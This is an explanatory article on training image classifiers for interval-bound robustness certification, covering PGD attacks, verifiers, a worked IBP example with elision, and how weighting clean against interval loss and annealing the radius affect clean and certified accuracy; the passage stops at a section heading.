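# Training neural networks for interval-bound certification: mixing clean and worst-case losses and annealing the perturbation radius

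## What a robustness certificate is and how it is measured

A neural network that classifies images can change its answer when an image is altered too slightly for a person to notice. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size will alter the network's answer for one particular image. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is among the methods that need the least computation to produce such a proof. It starts with a range of values for each pixel and calculates, layer by layer, a range that each output cannot leave. For an ordinary network, these ranges are usually too wide to prove anything. Training the network on the bounds themselves can make them narrow enough to be useful, provided the training follows the recipe in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018). The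 strongest methods still rely on interval bounds, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026).

The classifiers in question take in the brightness values of an image's pixels, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and put out one number per class. These numbers are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. Training also needs a single number that measures how wrong the network is on an image. The usual choice is cross-entropy: exponentiate the logits, divide each by their sum so that they become probabilities, and take minus the logarithm of the probability that falls to the correct class. With z_j for the logit of class j and y for the correct class,

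loss = −log( exp(z_y) / Σ_j exp(z_j) ).

The loss is about 0.01 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, and about 2.3 when it gives a probability of 0.1. Training adjusts the weights over many passes through the data to reduce the average loss. The clean loss is the average loss on the original, unperturbed images.

A low clean loss does not protect a network against adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ very little from a correctly classified image but that the network misclassifies. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until it classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. They then used the gradient of the loss to shift each pixel by 0.3 in the direction that would increase the loss, and accuracy fell to 6.4%.

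A robustness certificate covers a specified set of changes to an image. Work on interval training uses the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an image x, which contains every image in which no pixel differs from its value in x by more than ε. All the pixels may change at once, independently of one another. The set is a box with one dimension per pixel, which is part of why interval arithmetic suits it. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so its box has 2^784 corners. That is too many to check, and checking them all would not be enough because the most harmful image may lie elsewhere in the box. A certificate for x at radius ε is a proof that z_y exceeds z_j, for every wrong class j, at every point of that box.

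### Attacks and verifiers

Mądry and colleagues wrote robust training as one optimisation inside another:

min_θ E[ max_(‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, δ for the change to the image, L for the cross-entropy, and E for the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximum is the true worst-case loss, the highest loss that any allowed change can cause. The outer minimisation is a search for weights that make the average of this loss small. Computing the inner maximum exactly is NP-hard, so the time required by any known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and a training run would need to compute it millions of times. Training therefore uses an estimate, which can be too high or too low.

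Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, can underestimate the worst-case loss. It starts from a random point in the box and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Then it moves every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls any pixel that has left the box back in, and repeats. On MNIST at radius 0.3, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01. The final loss is that of an actual allowed image, so the true maximum is at least that high, but PGD does not determine how much higher it is. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found the final losses tightly clustered, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

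Gowal and colleagues found such a peak in a small convolutional network. They ran PGD on an image of an "eight" at radius 0.1 for 200 steps with 10 restarts, and the network still classified the worst image PGD found as an "eight". An exhaustive search of the same box then found an image that the network classified as a "two". *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, the conference version of the same work, describes this network as "empirically robust but not provably robust".

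PGD overstates a network's robustness only slightly at small radii, but by more at larger ones. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) compares PGD with exact results for a series of MNIST networks of the same design, each trained for its own radius. At radius 0.1, PGD found adversarial examples for 4.11% of the test images (counting those the network already misclassified), while the exact figure was 4.38%. At 0.3 the figures were 22.70% and 25.79%, and at 0.4 they were 39.22% and 48.98%.

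A verifier works from the other side. It computes a value that the loss cannot exceed anywhere in the box or, what serves the same purpose, a value below which the margin z_y − z_j cannot fall. If that lower limit on the margin is above zero for every wrong class, the box contains no adversarial example and the image has its certificate. For any image, then,

attack loss ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ verifier's bound.

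A successful attack disproves robustness, and a good enough bound proves it. A failed attack doesn't prove robustness, because it may have missed an adversarial example, and a bound that fails to prove robustness doesn't disprove it, because the bound may be loose. The interval loss, which is cross-entropy computed from interval bounds, is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so training on it can produce networks that a verifier can certify.

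### Clean, PGD and certified accuracy

Three percentages describe a trained network. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. PGD accuracy (many papers write "adversarial accuracy", and some use stronger attacks) is the share that it still classifies correctly after the attack has done its worst. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved the classification correct at every point of the box. Older papers often report verified error instead, which is 100% minus certified accuracy. The true robust accuracy sits among these, usually unknown:

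certified ≤ true robust ≤ PGD ≤ clean.

A certified image is robust by definition, and the network classifies a robust image correctly under any allowed attack, including PGD. An image that the network misclassifies without any change also counts as an error under attack, because leaving the image unchanged is one of the allowed perturbations.

Tjeng and colleagues report all four figures for one of their networks at radius 0.3. Clean accuracy was 88.60%. PGD accuracy was 77.30% and the best earlier verifier had certified only 64.97%, so the true robust accuracy lay somewhere in that 12-point gap. Their exact method put it at 74.21%, so about 3 points of the gap came from adversarial examples that PGD had missed and about 9 from robust inputs that the earlier verifier had failed to certify.

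The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can be far wider. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained an MNIST network on PGD examples and measured 98.97% accuracy under strong attacks at radius 0.1. They estimated its certified accuracy at roughly zero because their verifier failed on all of the first ten test images, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each. Ten images is a small sample, and the network may well be robust on most of the test set, but nobody can prove it in a practical amount of time. An interval-trained network in the same study had almost identical certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

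The verifier that left those 9 points of slack was incomplete. Instead of checking the exact set of outputs that the box can produce, an incomplete verifier checks a larger, simpler set that contains it. If the larger set contains no misclassification, neither does the exact set. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the misclassified point may lie outside the exact set. IBP is incomplete, as are methods such as CROWN, which enclose each nonlinear unit between two straight lines and are usually tighter but slower than IBP.

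A complete verifier works with the exact set and, given enough time, returns either a proof or an adversarial example for every image. Most of the computation goes into handling the ReLUs, the units that pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. If a ReLU's input keeps the same sign over the whole box, the unit is linear there and easy to handle. If the input can take either sign, the unit is unstable and the solver may have to work through both cases, so k unstable units give up to 2^k combinations. Training affects how many units are unstable, and can affect verification time more than network size does. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. The network trained on PGD examples had on average 546 unstable units per image, and verification took 136 seconds. The network trained on a provable bound had on average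 121, and verification took 3.5 seconds.

Current complete verifiers combine the two approaches in a scheme called branch and bound. They compute a quick bound, and where it is too loose, they split an unstable unit into its "on" and "off" cases and bound each one separately. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that tools of this type did best in the competition.

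Verification can take a long time, so evaluators set a time limit per image and count any image still undecided at the limit as not certified. Gowal and colleagues allowed ten minutes, then tried a looser, faster method on the undecided images and counted any still undecided as attackable. This can understate a network's robustness, but any other rule would credit the network with proofs that nobody has and would favour networks that are hard to analyse.

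The rule matters more now than it once did. In an example from Gowal and colleagues, 58 of 10,000 images ran out of time at radius 0.3, which could distort the verified error by at most 0.58 points. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks trained partly on interval bounds, each checked on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 2,994 of the 60,000 checks ended without an answer. The network with the most undecided images was a wide one for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at radius 2/255. It had a certified accuracy of 60.28% with another 14.33% of images undecided, so its true robust accuracy could be between 60.28% and 74.61%. A narrower network on the same test had 66.04% certified and 6.58% undecided, a range of 66.04% to 72.62%. The narrower network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the ranges overlap, so these figures don't show which network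 is more robust.

Certified accuracy depends on the network, the verifier and the time limit, so results from papers that use different verifiers or limits are not strictly comparable. The exact time limit may matter less than this suggests. When Kaulen and colleagues cut theirs from 1,000 seconds to 100 on CIFAR-10, the best trade-offs they had identified between clean and certified accuracy stayed the same, and the verification time for one method at a perturbation radius of 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208.

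### The standard tests and the training recipe

Most papers report some or all of five tests, and Mao and colleagues report all five. The last column below gives the clean accuracy of their standard network after ordinary training, as a baseline for measuring how much accuracy is lost with certified training.

| Test set | Images | Radius ε | Largest change, in steps of 1/255 | Clean accuracy, ordinary training |
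|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 10 classes | 0.1 | 25.5 | 99.50% |
| MNIST | same | 0.3 | 76.5 | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | colour photographs, 32 × 32 pixels, 10 classes | 2/255 | 2 | 91.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | same | 8/255 | 8 | 91.27% |
| Tiny ImageNet | colour photographs, 64 × 64 pixels, 200 classes | 1/255 | 1 | 47.96% |

The fractions come from image files, which store brightness in 256 levels. A change of one or two levels is invisible in practice, and eight levels show at most as a faint grain in smooth areas. At the MNIST radius of 0.3, however, the black background can turn a clearly visible mottled grey. The digit stays legible because MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, so a background raised to 0.3 is still well below a stroke lowered to 0.7. Mądry and colleagues point out that once every pixel may move by more than 0.5, an attacker can turn any image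 into a uniform grey, and no classifier can recover the label.

These tests define a small change narrowly. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it usually moves the image far outside the box, where the certificate does not apply. A certified accuracy of 60% describes only the fixed test set on which it was measured, and each new image needs its own proof.

To raise certified accuracy with IBP, one trains the network to make the interval loss small. Gowal and colleagues found that minimising this loss directly was difficult and gave unstable results, so they made two changes. First, they minimise κ times the clean loss plus 1 − κ times the interval loss, with κ starting at 1 and falling during training. Second, they increase the perturbation radius from 0, where the two losses are identical, to a final value ε_train, which may be larger than ε_test, the radius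 used for certification. They considered the growing radius the more important change and described it as necessary.

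## Computing interval bounds and the loss built on them

IBP passes the whole box of allowed images through the network and computes a lower and an upper bound for each unit, whereas an ordinary forward pass computes one value per unit for a single image. Two rules cover most of the layers in an image classifier. One is for affine layers, such as fully connected and convolutional layers, which compute weighted sums of their inputs and add a constant. The other is for activation functions that never decrease as their input rises, such as ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid.

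### One pass through the layers

The pass starts from the input box, where the interval of pixel i has centre x_i and half-width ε. For an affine layer with weights W and constants b, Gowal and colleagues compute the centres μ′ and half-widths r′ of the outputs from the centres μ and half-widths r of the inputs:

μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

Here |W| is the matrix W with all its minus signs removed. The bounds are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′.

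The formula for μ′ applies the ordinary layer to the centre of the box, and the formula for r′ adds up the largest possible shifts. An input that can move by r_i changes output k by at most |W_ki| r_i, and since the inputs of a box move independently, all of these shifts can push output k in the same direction. Some point of the incoming box therefore reaches each end of the interval, so the interval is exact for any single output. Working with centres and half-widths is also faster because it takes only two matrix products. Computing the two ends directly takes four, since a negative weight makes an input's upper end contribute to the output's lower end.

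Activation functions are easier to bound. A ReLU never decreases, so IBP gets its lowest and highest outputs by applying it to the two ends of the input interval. An interval from −0.2 to 0.6 becomes one from 0 to 0.6, which is again exact for that unit. The centre moves from 0.2 to 0.3, but a ReLU leaves an input of 0.2 unchanged. After an unstable ReLU, the centre of the interval is therefore no longer the value that the original image produces, so the clean logits need a separate forward pass.

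Only the formula for the first affine layer depends directly on the ℓ∞ box. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that for other limits on the perturbation, such as a cap on its Euclidean length, it is enough to change that formula.

At the end of the pass every logit has a lower and an upper bound. The least favourable combination puts the true class y at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound:

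ẑ_y = lower bound of z_y

ẑ_j = upper bound of z_j, for every j ≠ y

These are the worst-case logits. If ẑ_y is still the largest of them, the image is certified. The interval loss is the cross-entropy computed from ẑ, and training adds it, with weight 1 − κ, to the clean loss. The calculation uses only matrix products, absolute values and activation functions, so backpropagation can compute its gradients as it does for an ordinary loss.

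### Why the interval loss is an upper bound

Cross-entropy depends on the logits only through the margins between the true class and the others. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction inside the logarithm by exp(z_y) gives

loss = log( 1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(−(z_y − z_j)) ).

This is the form used by Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, whose method still trains on the interval loss, alongside a term computed from attacks. The loss falls whenever a margin rises. Now let m_j be a number that the margin z_y − z_j cannot fall below anywhere in the box. With worst-case logits, m_j = ẑ_y − ẑ_j. At every allowed image each exponential is at most exp(−m_j), so the loss is at most

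log( 1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(−m_j) ),

which is the interval loss. Since that holds at every point of the box, it holds at the most harmful one. Zhang and colleagues credit the inequality to Wong and Kolter (2018). It is true of any valid lower bounds on the margins, whichever method produces them, and the higher the bounds, the closer the loss comes to the true worst case.

With three or more classes, the interval loss can exceed the true worst-case loss even if every m_j is exact. One change to an image of a "4" may bring it closest to a "9", and a different change may bring it closest to a "7". The interval loss combines both worst cases, even if no single perturbed image produces both. This does not weaken the certificate, which only requires each margin to stay above zero.

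### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two logits:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

z0 = h1 + 2·h2 − 1.5

z1 = h2

The hidden layer has weights W1 = [[1, −1], [1, 1]] and no biases. The input is x = (1, 0.5), the true class is 0, and input values may exceed 1. Without perturbation, h1 is 0.5 and h2 is 1.5, so z0 is 2 and z1 is 1.5. The margin z0 − z1 is 0.5, and the clean loss is log(1 + exp(−0.5)) = 0.474.

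At ε = 0.1, x1 runs from 0.9 to 1.1 and x2 from 0.4 to 0.6. Each row of |W1| is (1, 1), so both hidden units get a half-width of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Their intervals are 0.3 to 0.7 and 1.3 to 1.7. Both lie above zero, so the ReLUs pass them on unchanged. In the last layer z0 has centre 2 and half-width 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, and z1 has centre 1.5 and half-width 0.2:

z0 lies between 1.4 and 2.6

z1 lies between 1.3 and 1.7

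The worst-case logits are 1.4 for class 0 and 1.7 for class 1. The margin is −0.3, so the bounds do not certify the image, and the loss is 0.854.

This bound is much too pessimistic because the hidden unit h2 can't have two values at once. For z0 to fall to 1.4, h2 has to be 1.3, and for z1 to rise to 1.7, h2 has to be 1.7.

### Elision of the last layer

Gowal and colleagues remove this contradiction by a step they call elision. A certificate depends on the margin, and the margin is itself a weighted sum of the hidden units, so they subtract the logits first and compute the bound afterwards. In the example,

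z0 − z1 = h1 + 2·h2 − 1.5 − h2 = h1 + h2 − 1.5.

The lowest value over the hidden intervals is 0.3 + 1.3 − 1.5 = 0.1, so the image is now certified. The interval loss drops from 0.854 to 0.644.

For a general network, let W_y and W_j be the rows of the last weight matrix that belong to the true class and to class j, and let μ and r be the centres and half-widths of the last hidden layer. With elision, the lower bound on the margin is

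m_j = (W_y − W_j)μ + b_y − b_j − |W_y − W_j| r.

Without it, the last term is (|W_y| + |W_j|) r, which is never smaller. The two versions differ only at hidden units whose weights to the two classes have the same sign. At each such unit, the difference is twice the unit's half-width times the smaller of the two weights' magnitudes. In the example, h2 has a half-width of 0.2 and weights of 2 and 1, so the difference is 2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, which accounts for the full increase in the bound from −0.3 to 0.1. h1 adds nothing because it has no connection to z1.

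In practice, the subtraction is built into the last weight matrix, so the last layer outputs margins instead of logits. The inputs to cross-entropy are then 0 for the true class and −m_j for every other class. The same method works for any property that is a linear condition on the logits.

### The slack that remains

The elided bound of 0.1 is valid but still not exact. Both ReLUs are on throughout the box, so the true margin is

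(x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2) − 1.5 = 2·x1 − 1.5.

The second input, x2, cancels, so the margin depends only on x1. It is lowest at x1 = 0.9, where it is 0.3. IBP gives 0.1 because it combines the lowest values of h1 and h2, which cannot occur together. With x1 at 0.9, h1 falls to 0.3 only if x2 is 0.6, and h2 falls to 1.3 only if x2 is 0.4. Each unit's interval is correct, but the two separate intervals do not capture that both units depend on the same x2.

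Doubling the radius to 0.2 increases the slack enough that certification fails. The hidden intervals become 0.1 to 0.9 and 1.1 to 1.9, so the elided bound is 0.1 + 1.1 − 1.5 = −0.3. The true lowest margin is 2 × 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.1, so the network is robust at this radius, but IBP fails to prove it.

| | Lowest margin, ε = 0.1 | Loss, ε = 0.1 | Lowest margin, ε = 0.2 | Loss, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
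| IBP without elision | −0.3 | 0.854 | −1.1 | 1.387 |
| IBP with elision | 0.1 | 0.644 | −0.3 | 0.854 |
| True worst case | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.1 | 0.644 |

In this network, the lowest margin falls linearly as the radius ε grows, at least up to 0.25. IBP's lower bound on the margin is 0.5 − 8ε without elision and 0.5 − 4ε with it, while the true minimum is 0.5 − 2ε. IBP can therefore certify any radius below 0.0625 without elision and below 0.125 with it, while the network is actually robust up to 0.25.

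This slack comes from putting an axis-aligned box around a set of a different shape. The ReLUs add none, because they behave as linear units here. At ε = 0.1, the pairs (h1, h2) that the network can produce form a diamond with corners at (0.3, 1.5), (0.7, 1.5), (0.5, 1.3) and (0.5, 1.7). The box around the diamond has twice its area, and the point that makes the bound loose, (0.3, 1.3), is a corner of the box outside the diamond.

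At each further layer, IBP puts a new box around the image of the previous one, so the slack can multiply. Suppose ten layers in a row have the weights W1, with biases large enough to keep every ReLU on. Each layer doubles the half-widths that IBP computes, so they grow from ε to 1,024ε. Together, the ten layers actually rotate the input box by a quarter turn and enlarge it by a factor of 32, so the true half-width is 32ε.

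A method can avoid this by tracking the shared inputs. Write x1 = 1 + 0.1·e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.1·e2, where e1 and e2 each run from −1 to 1. Then h1 is 0.5 + 0.1·e1 − 0.1·e2, h2 is 1.5 + 0.1·e1 + 0.1·e2, and the margin is 0.5 + 0.2·e1, which cannot fall below 0.3. A set described this way is a zonotope. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) treats the box as the special case of a zonotope with no shared terms, and gives its own example of a dependence that only the zonotope preserves. Linear relaxation methods such as CROWN would also find the exact answer in the small network, because they express the margin in terms of the original inputs before bounding it. However, these methods have to carry many more coefficients through the network.

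The other way to remove the slack is to change the weights. Replacing W1 with [[1, 0], [1, 0]] makes both hidden units equal x1. The margin is still 2·x1 − 1.5 and the clean loss is still 0.474, but both units now reach their lowest values at the same input, so the elided bound equals the true worst case at both radii. The looseness of IBP therefore depends on how a network computes its margin as well as on the margin itself. Training can reduce this looseness because it changes the weights. At ε = 0.1, moving from the old weights to the new ones lowers the interval loss from 0.644 to 0.554 without changing the margin anywhere in the box.

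### Earlier box training and the changes of 2018

Training on interval bounds predates the recipe that made it competitive. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, took the idea from abstract interpretation, which analyses a computer program by running it on sets of values instead of single values. They described several kinds of set that trade speed against precision. Later papers call training with one of these, the box, IBP. Zhang and colleagues note that it already scaled to much larger networks than some other certified training methods of the time.

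Gowal and colleagues kept the box but replaced the loss, added elision and introduced a gradual increase of the radius. Earlier work had suggested that better certificates required tighter bounds that took more computation, such as zonotopes, but Gowal and colleagues argued that the box was sufficient if the network was trained in the right way.

The two papers give their CIFAR-10 radii in different units. Many training programs normalise an image by subtracting an average brightness and dividing by a standard deviation, which also stretches the input box. Mirman and colleagues measured their radii after this step. Gowal and colleagues confirmed with them that their radius of 0.03 corresponds to only about 2/255 on the scale from 0 to 1, not to 8/255 (0.031).

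The older loss applied softplus, log(1 + exp(−m_j)), to each wrong class separately, whereas cross-entropy puts all the classes inside one logarithm. The two are identical with a single wrong class, as in the worked example, but can behave quite differently with nine. If all nine margin bounds are well below zero, the softplus loss has a gradient of magnitude close to 1 with respect to each bound. With cross-entropy, the nine gradient magnitudes sum to at most 1, and most of that total goes to the classes with the worst bounds.

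Gowal and colleagues tested the loss and elision separately on MNIST at a radius of 0.4, which they chose to push IBP to its limit. They trained each combination ten times on networks of three sizes. All runs increased the radius gradually, and none of the networks learned without this. The table gives the median verified error, computed with IBP.

| Loss | Elision in training | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
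|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | no | 30.09% | 20.24% | 18.32% |
| Softplus | yes | 26.21% | 19.96% | 18.03% |
| Cross-entropy | no | 25.67% | 18.10% | 16.39% |
| Cross-entropy | yes | 24.94% | 18.02% | 16.33% |

Most of the reduction in error came from changing the loss from softplus to cross-entropy. Without elision, this change lowered the error by 4.42 points in the small network and by about 2 points in the other two. Elision lowered the small network's error by 3.88 points under softplus, but by only 0.73 points under cross-entropy. Because the two gains overlap, making both changes lowered the small network's error by 5.15 points, less than the sum of their separate effects.

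In the large network, elision with cross-entropy changed the median by 0.06 points. The middle half of the ten runs ranged from 16.00% to 16.74% with elision and from 15.73% to 17.11% without it, so a difference that small could easily be chance. However, the effect had the same direction in all six comparisons. The test also understates elision's overall benefit, because the evaluation used elision for every network, including those trained without it. The table therefore shows only how elision affects training, not the direct gain from a tighter bound during certification.

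The authors attribute the shrinking gains to a larger network having more room to adapt until even a cruder bound is tight. Network size mattered more than either refinement. With both refinements in place, the large network's error was 8.6 points lower than the small network's.

### What the bounds cost

An IBP pass takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes, one for the centres and one for the half-widths. In a network of L layers with n units each, a forward pass takes on the order of L·n² operations. A full CROWN calculation traces the bounds of every hidden unit back to the input, which according to Zhang and colleagues takes roughly L·n times as many operations as a forward pass. For ten fully connected layers of 1,000 units, that factor would be 10,000.

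Gowal and colleagues timed the training methods on their small MNIST network, using a single graphics card. The times are per epoch, or one pass through the training images.

| Training method | Time per epoch | Compared with standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.5 seconds | 1 |
| IBP | 3.5 seconds | 2.3 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 8.5 seconds | 5.7 |
| Wong and colleagues (2018), linear relaxation | 2 minutes | 80 |

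PGD training is slower than IBP because every step of the attack needs its own gradient. The relaxation method takes 2 minutes per epoch even with random projections, a shortcut meant to reduce its computation. At these speeds, 100 epochs take about 6 minutes with IBP and 3 hours 20 minutes with the relaxation.

The saving let Gowal and colleagues train larger networks. They could not run the relaxation method on anything bigger than their medium network, which has 47,000 hidden units in its CIFAR-10 version. With IBP they trained a network with 230,000 and had enough computing time left to try many more settings of the training schedule.

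## Weighting the clean loss against the interval loss

One of the settings that Gowal and colleagues could afford to vary was κ, the mixing coefficient in their training objective:

L = κ · (clean loss) + (1 − κ) · (interval loss)

At κ = 1, this is ordinary training, with no term that rewards narrow bounds. At κ = 1/2, the two losses count equally. At κ = 0, only the interval loss remains, so training directly minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This still limits the clean loss, which can never exceed the interval loss.

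At radius 0, the choice of κ makes no difference because every half-width in the network is 0, so the worst-case logits equal the ordinary logits and the clean and interval losses are equal. The difference between the two losses grows with the radius.

### What each term does to the weights

Both losses have the form log(1 + Σ exp(−m_j)). In the clean loss, m_j is the margin over class j at the original image, and in the interval loss it is IBP's lower bound on that margin. The slope with respect to m_j is −p_j, where p_j is the softmax probability of the wrong class j under that loss's logits. IBP's bound equals the margin at the centres of the last hidden intervals minus a term that grows with their widths, so gradient descent can lower the interval loss by raising the central margin or by narrowing the intervals, whereas the clean loss has no width term.

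If the first layer is h1 = ReLU(x1 − a·x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + a·x2), lowering a from 1 to 0 gradually turns the worked network from the previous section into the version whose bounds are exact. The margin stays the same, so the clean loss is flat in a and only the interval term moves the network in this direction. IBP's bound is 0.5 − 2ε(1 + a), so at ε = 0.2 the interval loss falls from 0.854 to 0.644.

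Other changes lower one loss but raise the other. At ε = 0.2 the original network classifies the image correctly with a margin of 0.5, but IBP's lower bound on the margin is −0.3. Multiplying the whole last layer by a number slightly above 1 moves both figures away from zero, which lowers the clean loss and raises the interval loss. The slopes of the two losses with respect to this multiplier are −0.189 and 0.172, so gradient descent enlarges the logits if κ is above about 0.48 and shrinks them if it is below. If the logits shrink all the way to zero, the network gives every class the same logit. With ten classes its interval loss is then log 10, or 2.30, at any radius, which can be lower than the loss from very loose bounds even though the network is useless.

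κ sets how much each loss counts in the total, but this can be very different from how much each loss changes the network's weights. Suppose a two-class network has a clean margin of 5 on some image and an IBP bound of −3. The clean loss has a slope of magnitude 0.007 with respect to the margin, and the interval loss has one of 0.95 with respect to the bound. Even at κ = 0.9, the weighted slope of the interval loss is about 16 times that of the clean loss.

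### The mixture is not a bound, but the certificates hold

The unperturbed image is one of the points in the box, so

clean loss ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ interval loss.

A weighted average of the two outer quantities cannot exceed the larger one, so for any κ from 0 to 1 the mixture is at most the interval loss. It can land on either side of the true worst-case loss. In the worked network at ε = 0.2, with a = 1, the clean loss is 0.474, the true worst-case loss 0.644 and the interval loss 0.854:

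- κ = 1/2 gives 0.664, slightly above the true worst-case loss.
- κ = 3/4 gives 0.569, well below it.

The crossing point is at κ ≈ 0.55 and moves as the bounds tighten. With a = 0, the interval loss equals the true worst-case loss of 0.644, and the mixed loss at κ = 1/2 is 0.559. When the bounds are exact, the mixed loss is therefore below the true worst-case loss for every κ above 0, unless the perturbation cannot raise the loss.

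The choice of κ does not affect whether a certificate is valid, because the verifier computes bounds that hold for the finished weights, however they were trained. Certificates for a network trained at κ = 1 are also valid, though there may be very few of them. κ does affect how many images the verifier can certify and how accurate the network is on clean images.

### The schedule of 2018

After a warm-up on the clean loss, Gowal and colleagues lowered κ linearly from 1 to a final value while raising the radius over the same steps. If the final value is 1/2, κ is 3/4 when the radius is halfway through its increase. κ reached its final value at step 12,000 of 60,000 on MNIST and step 55,000 of 100,000 on CIFAR-10, and stayed there for the remaining 80% and 45% of the steps, respectively.

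Accounts of that final value differ. Kaulen and colleagues say the schedule falls from 1 to 0, while *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues, 2019) says it falls from 1 to 1/2. The main text of the 2018 paper recommends 1/2 for all its datasets, but the appendix explains that the team ran both 0 and 1/2 and kept the better result.

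Gowal and colleagues reported a verified error of 68.44% on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, measured with IBP, but they told Zhang and colleagues that this figure required a loss on PGD examples in addition to the clean and interval losses. Without the PGD loss, the error was 73.52%, which is the fairer measure of what mixing the other two achieved on that test.

### Steadying the start and setting the final balance

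Gowal and colleagues scheduled κ and the radius to stabilise training and to get a good trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. Early in training, the bounds are loose and the interval loss provides a poor training signal, so a large κ helps by putting more weight on the clean loss. Late in training, κ determines the trade-off between the two accuracies.

We can tell the two apart using experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Their method, CROWN-IBP, keeps κ in the objective and uses interval bounds for the hidden layers, but it bounds the final margins by propagating CROWN's linear bounds back to the input. They trained Gowal's large network with both plain IBP and CROWN-IBP, using three κ schedules for each. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

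| Test | Method | κ = 0 throughout | κ from 1 to 0 | κ from 1 to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 96.55 / 90.24 | 97.26 / 91.27 | 97.88 / 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | CROWN-IBP | 97.16 / 92.35 | 97.83 / 92.97 | 98.18 / 92.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 61.46 / 44.79 | 60.78 / 44.81 | 66.23 / 41.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 71.09 / 53.57 | 73.81 / 49.47 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 40.59 / 28.78 | 41.57 / 29.19 | 50.99 / 27.32 |
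| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 45.98 / 33.06 | 44.73 / 32.24 | 54.53 / 30.45 |

The schedules "κ = 0 throughout" and "κ from 1 to 0" end on the same objective, so any difference between their results comes from the early phase. For IBP on MNIST, starting with the clean loss added 0.7 points of clean accuracy and 1.0 of certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it changed accuracy by at most about a point in either direction, and it slightly hurt CROWN-IBP at 8/255. That would make sense if CROWN-IBP's tighter early bounds already stabilize training, but differences this small may also be noise.

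How reliably training converges across different networks is a better test of the early phase than the accuracy of one large network. Zhang and colleagues also trained many small and medium-sized networks with ramp-ups of different lengths. With κ = 0 and a short ramp-up, IBP did not converge reliably on all of them.

The final value of κ had a much larger effect on CIFAR-10. At radius 8/255, ending at 1/2 instead of 0 raised IBP's clean accuracy by 9.4 points and lowered its certified accuracy by 1.9. The trade-off was less favourable at 2/255, where IBP gained 5.5 points of clean accuracy and lost 3.3 points of certified accuracy, and CROWN-IBP lost more certified accuracy than it gained in clean accuracy. On MNIST at radius 0.3, ending at 1/2 gave results at least as good on both measures. The trade-off reappeared for IBP when the same MNIST networks were certified at 0.4, where certified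 accuracy was 84.63% with a final κ of 1/2 and 85.20% with 0.

In a finer sweep on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Zhang and colleagues combined final values of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 with eleven starting values each. The balance depended largely on the final value and little on the starting value. They recommended going from 1 to 0 as a safe default and raising the final value if clean accuracy matters more.

CROWN-IBP has another coefficient, β, which mixes the IBP and CROWN-style lower bounds on the margin. A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the loss computed from it is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss. β therefore avoids the problem with κ, which mixes in the clean loss even though that is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

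### The resemblance to TRADES

Zhang and colleagues compare the mixture to TRADES, a method for training against attacks that a different group, Hongyang Zhang, Yu and colleagues, published in 2019. TRADES also adds a weighted robustness term to the clean loss, and the weight sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. But its robustness term doesn't use the correct label. It measures how far an attack can move the network's output from its output on the original image. At radius 0 that term vanishes, whereas the interval loss becomes the clean loss. A network with constant output would make the TRADES term zero, so TRADES needs the clean loss too, while the interval loss includes the label and can be used alone. The TRADES term also comes from an attack, so a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust.

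### Why later recipes dropped κ

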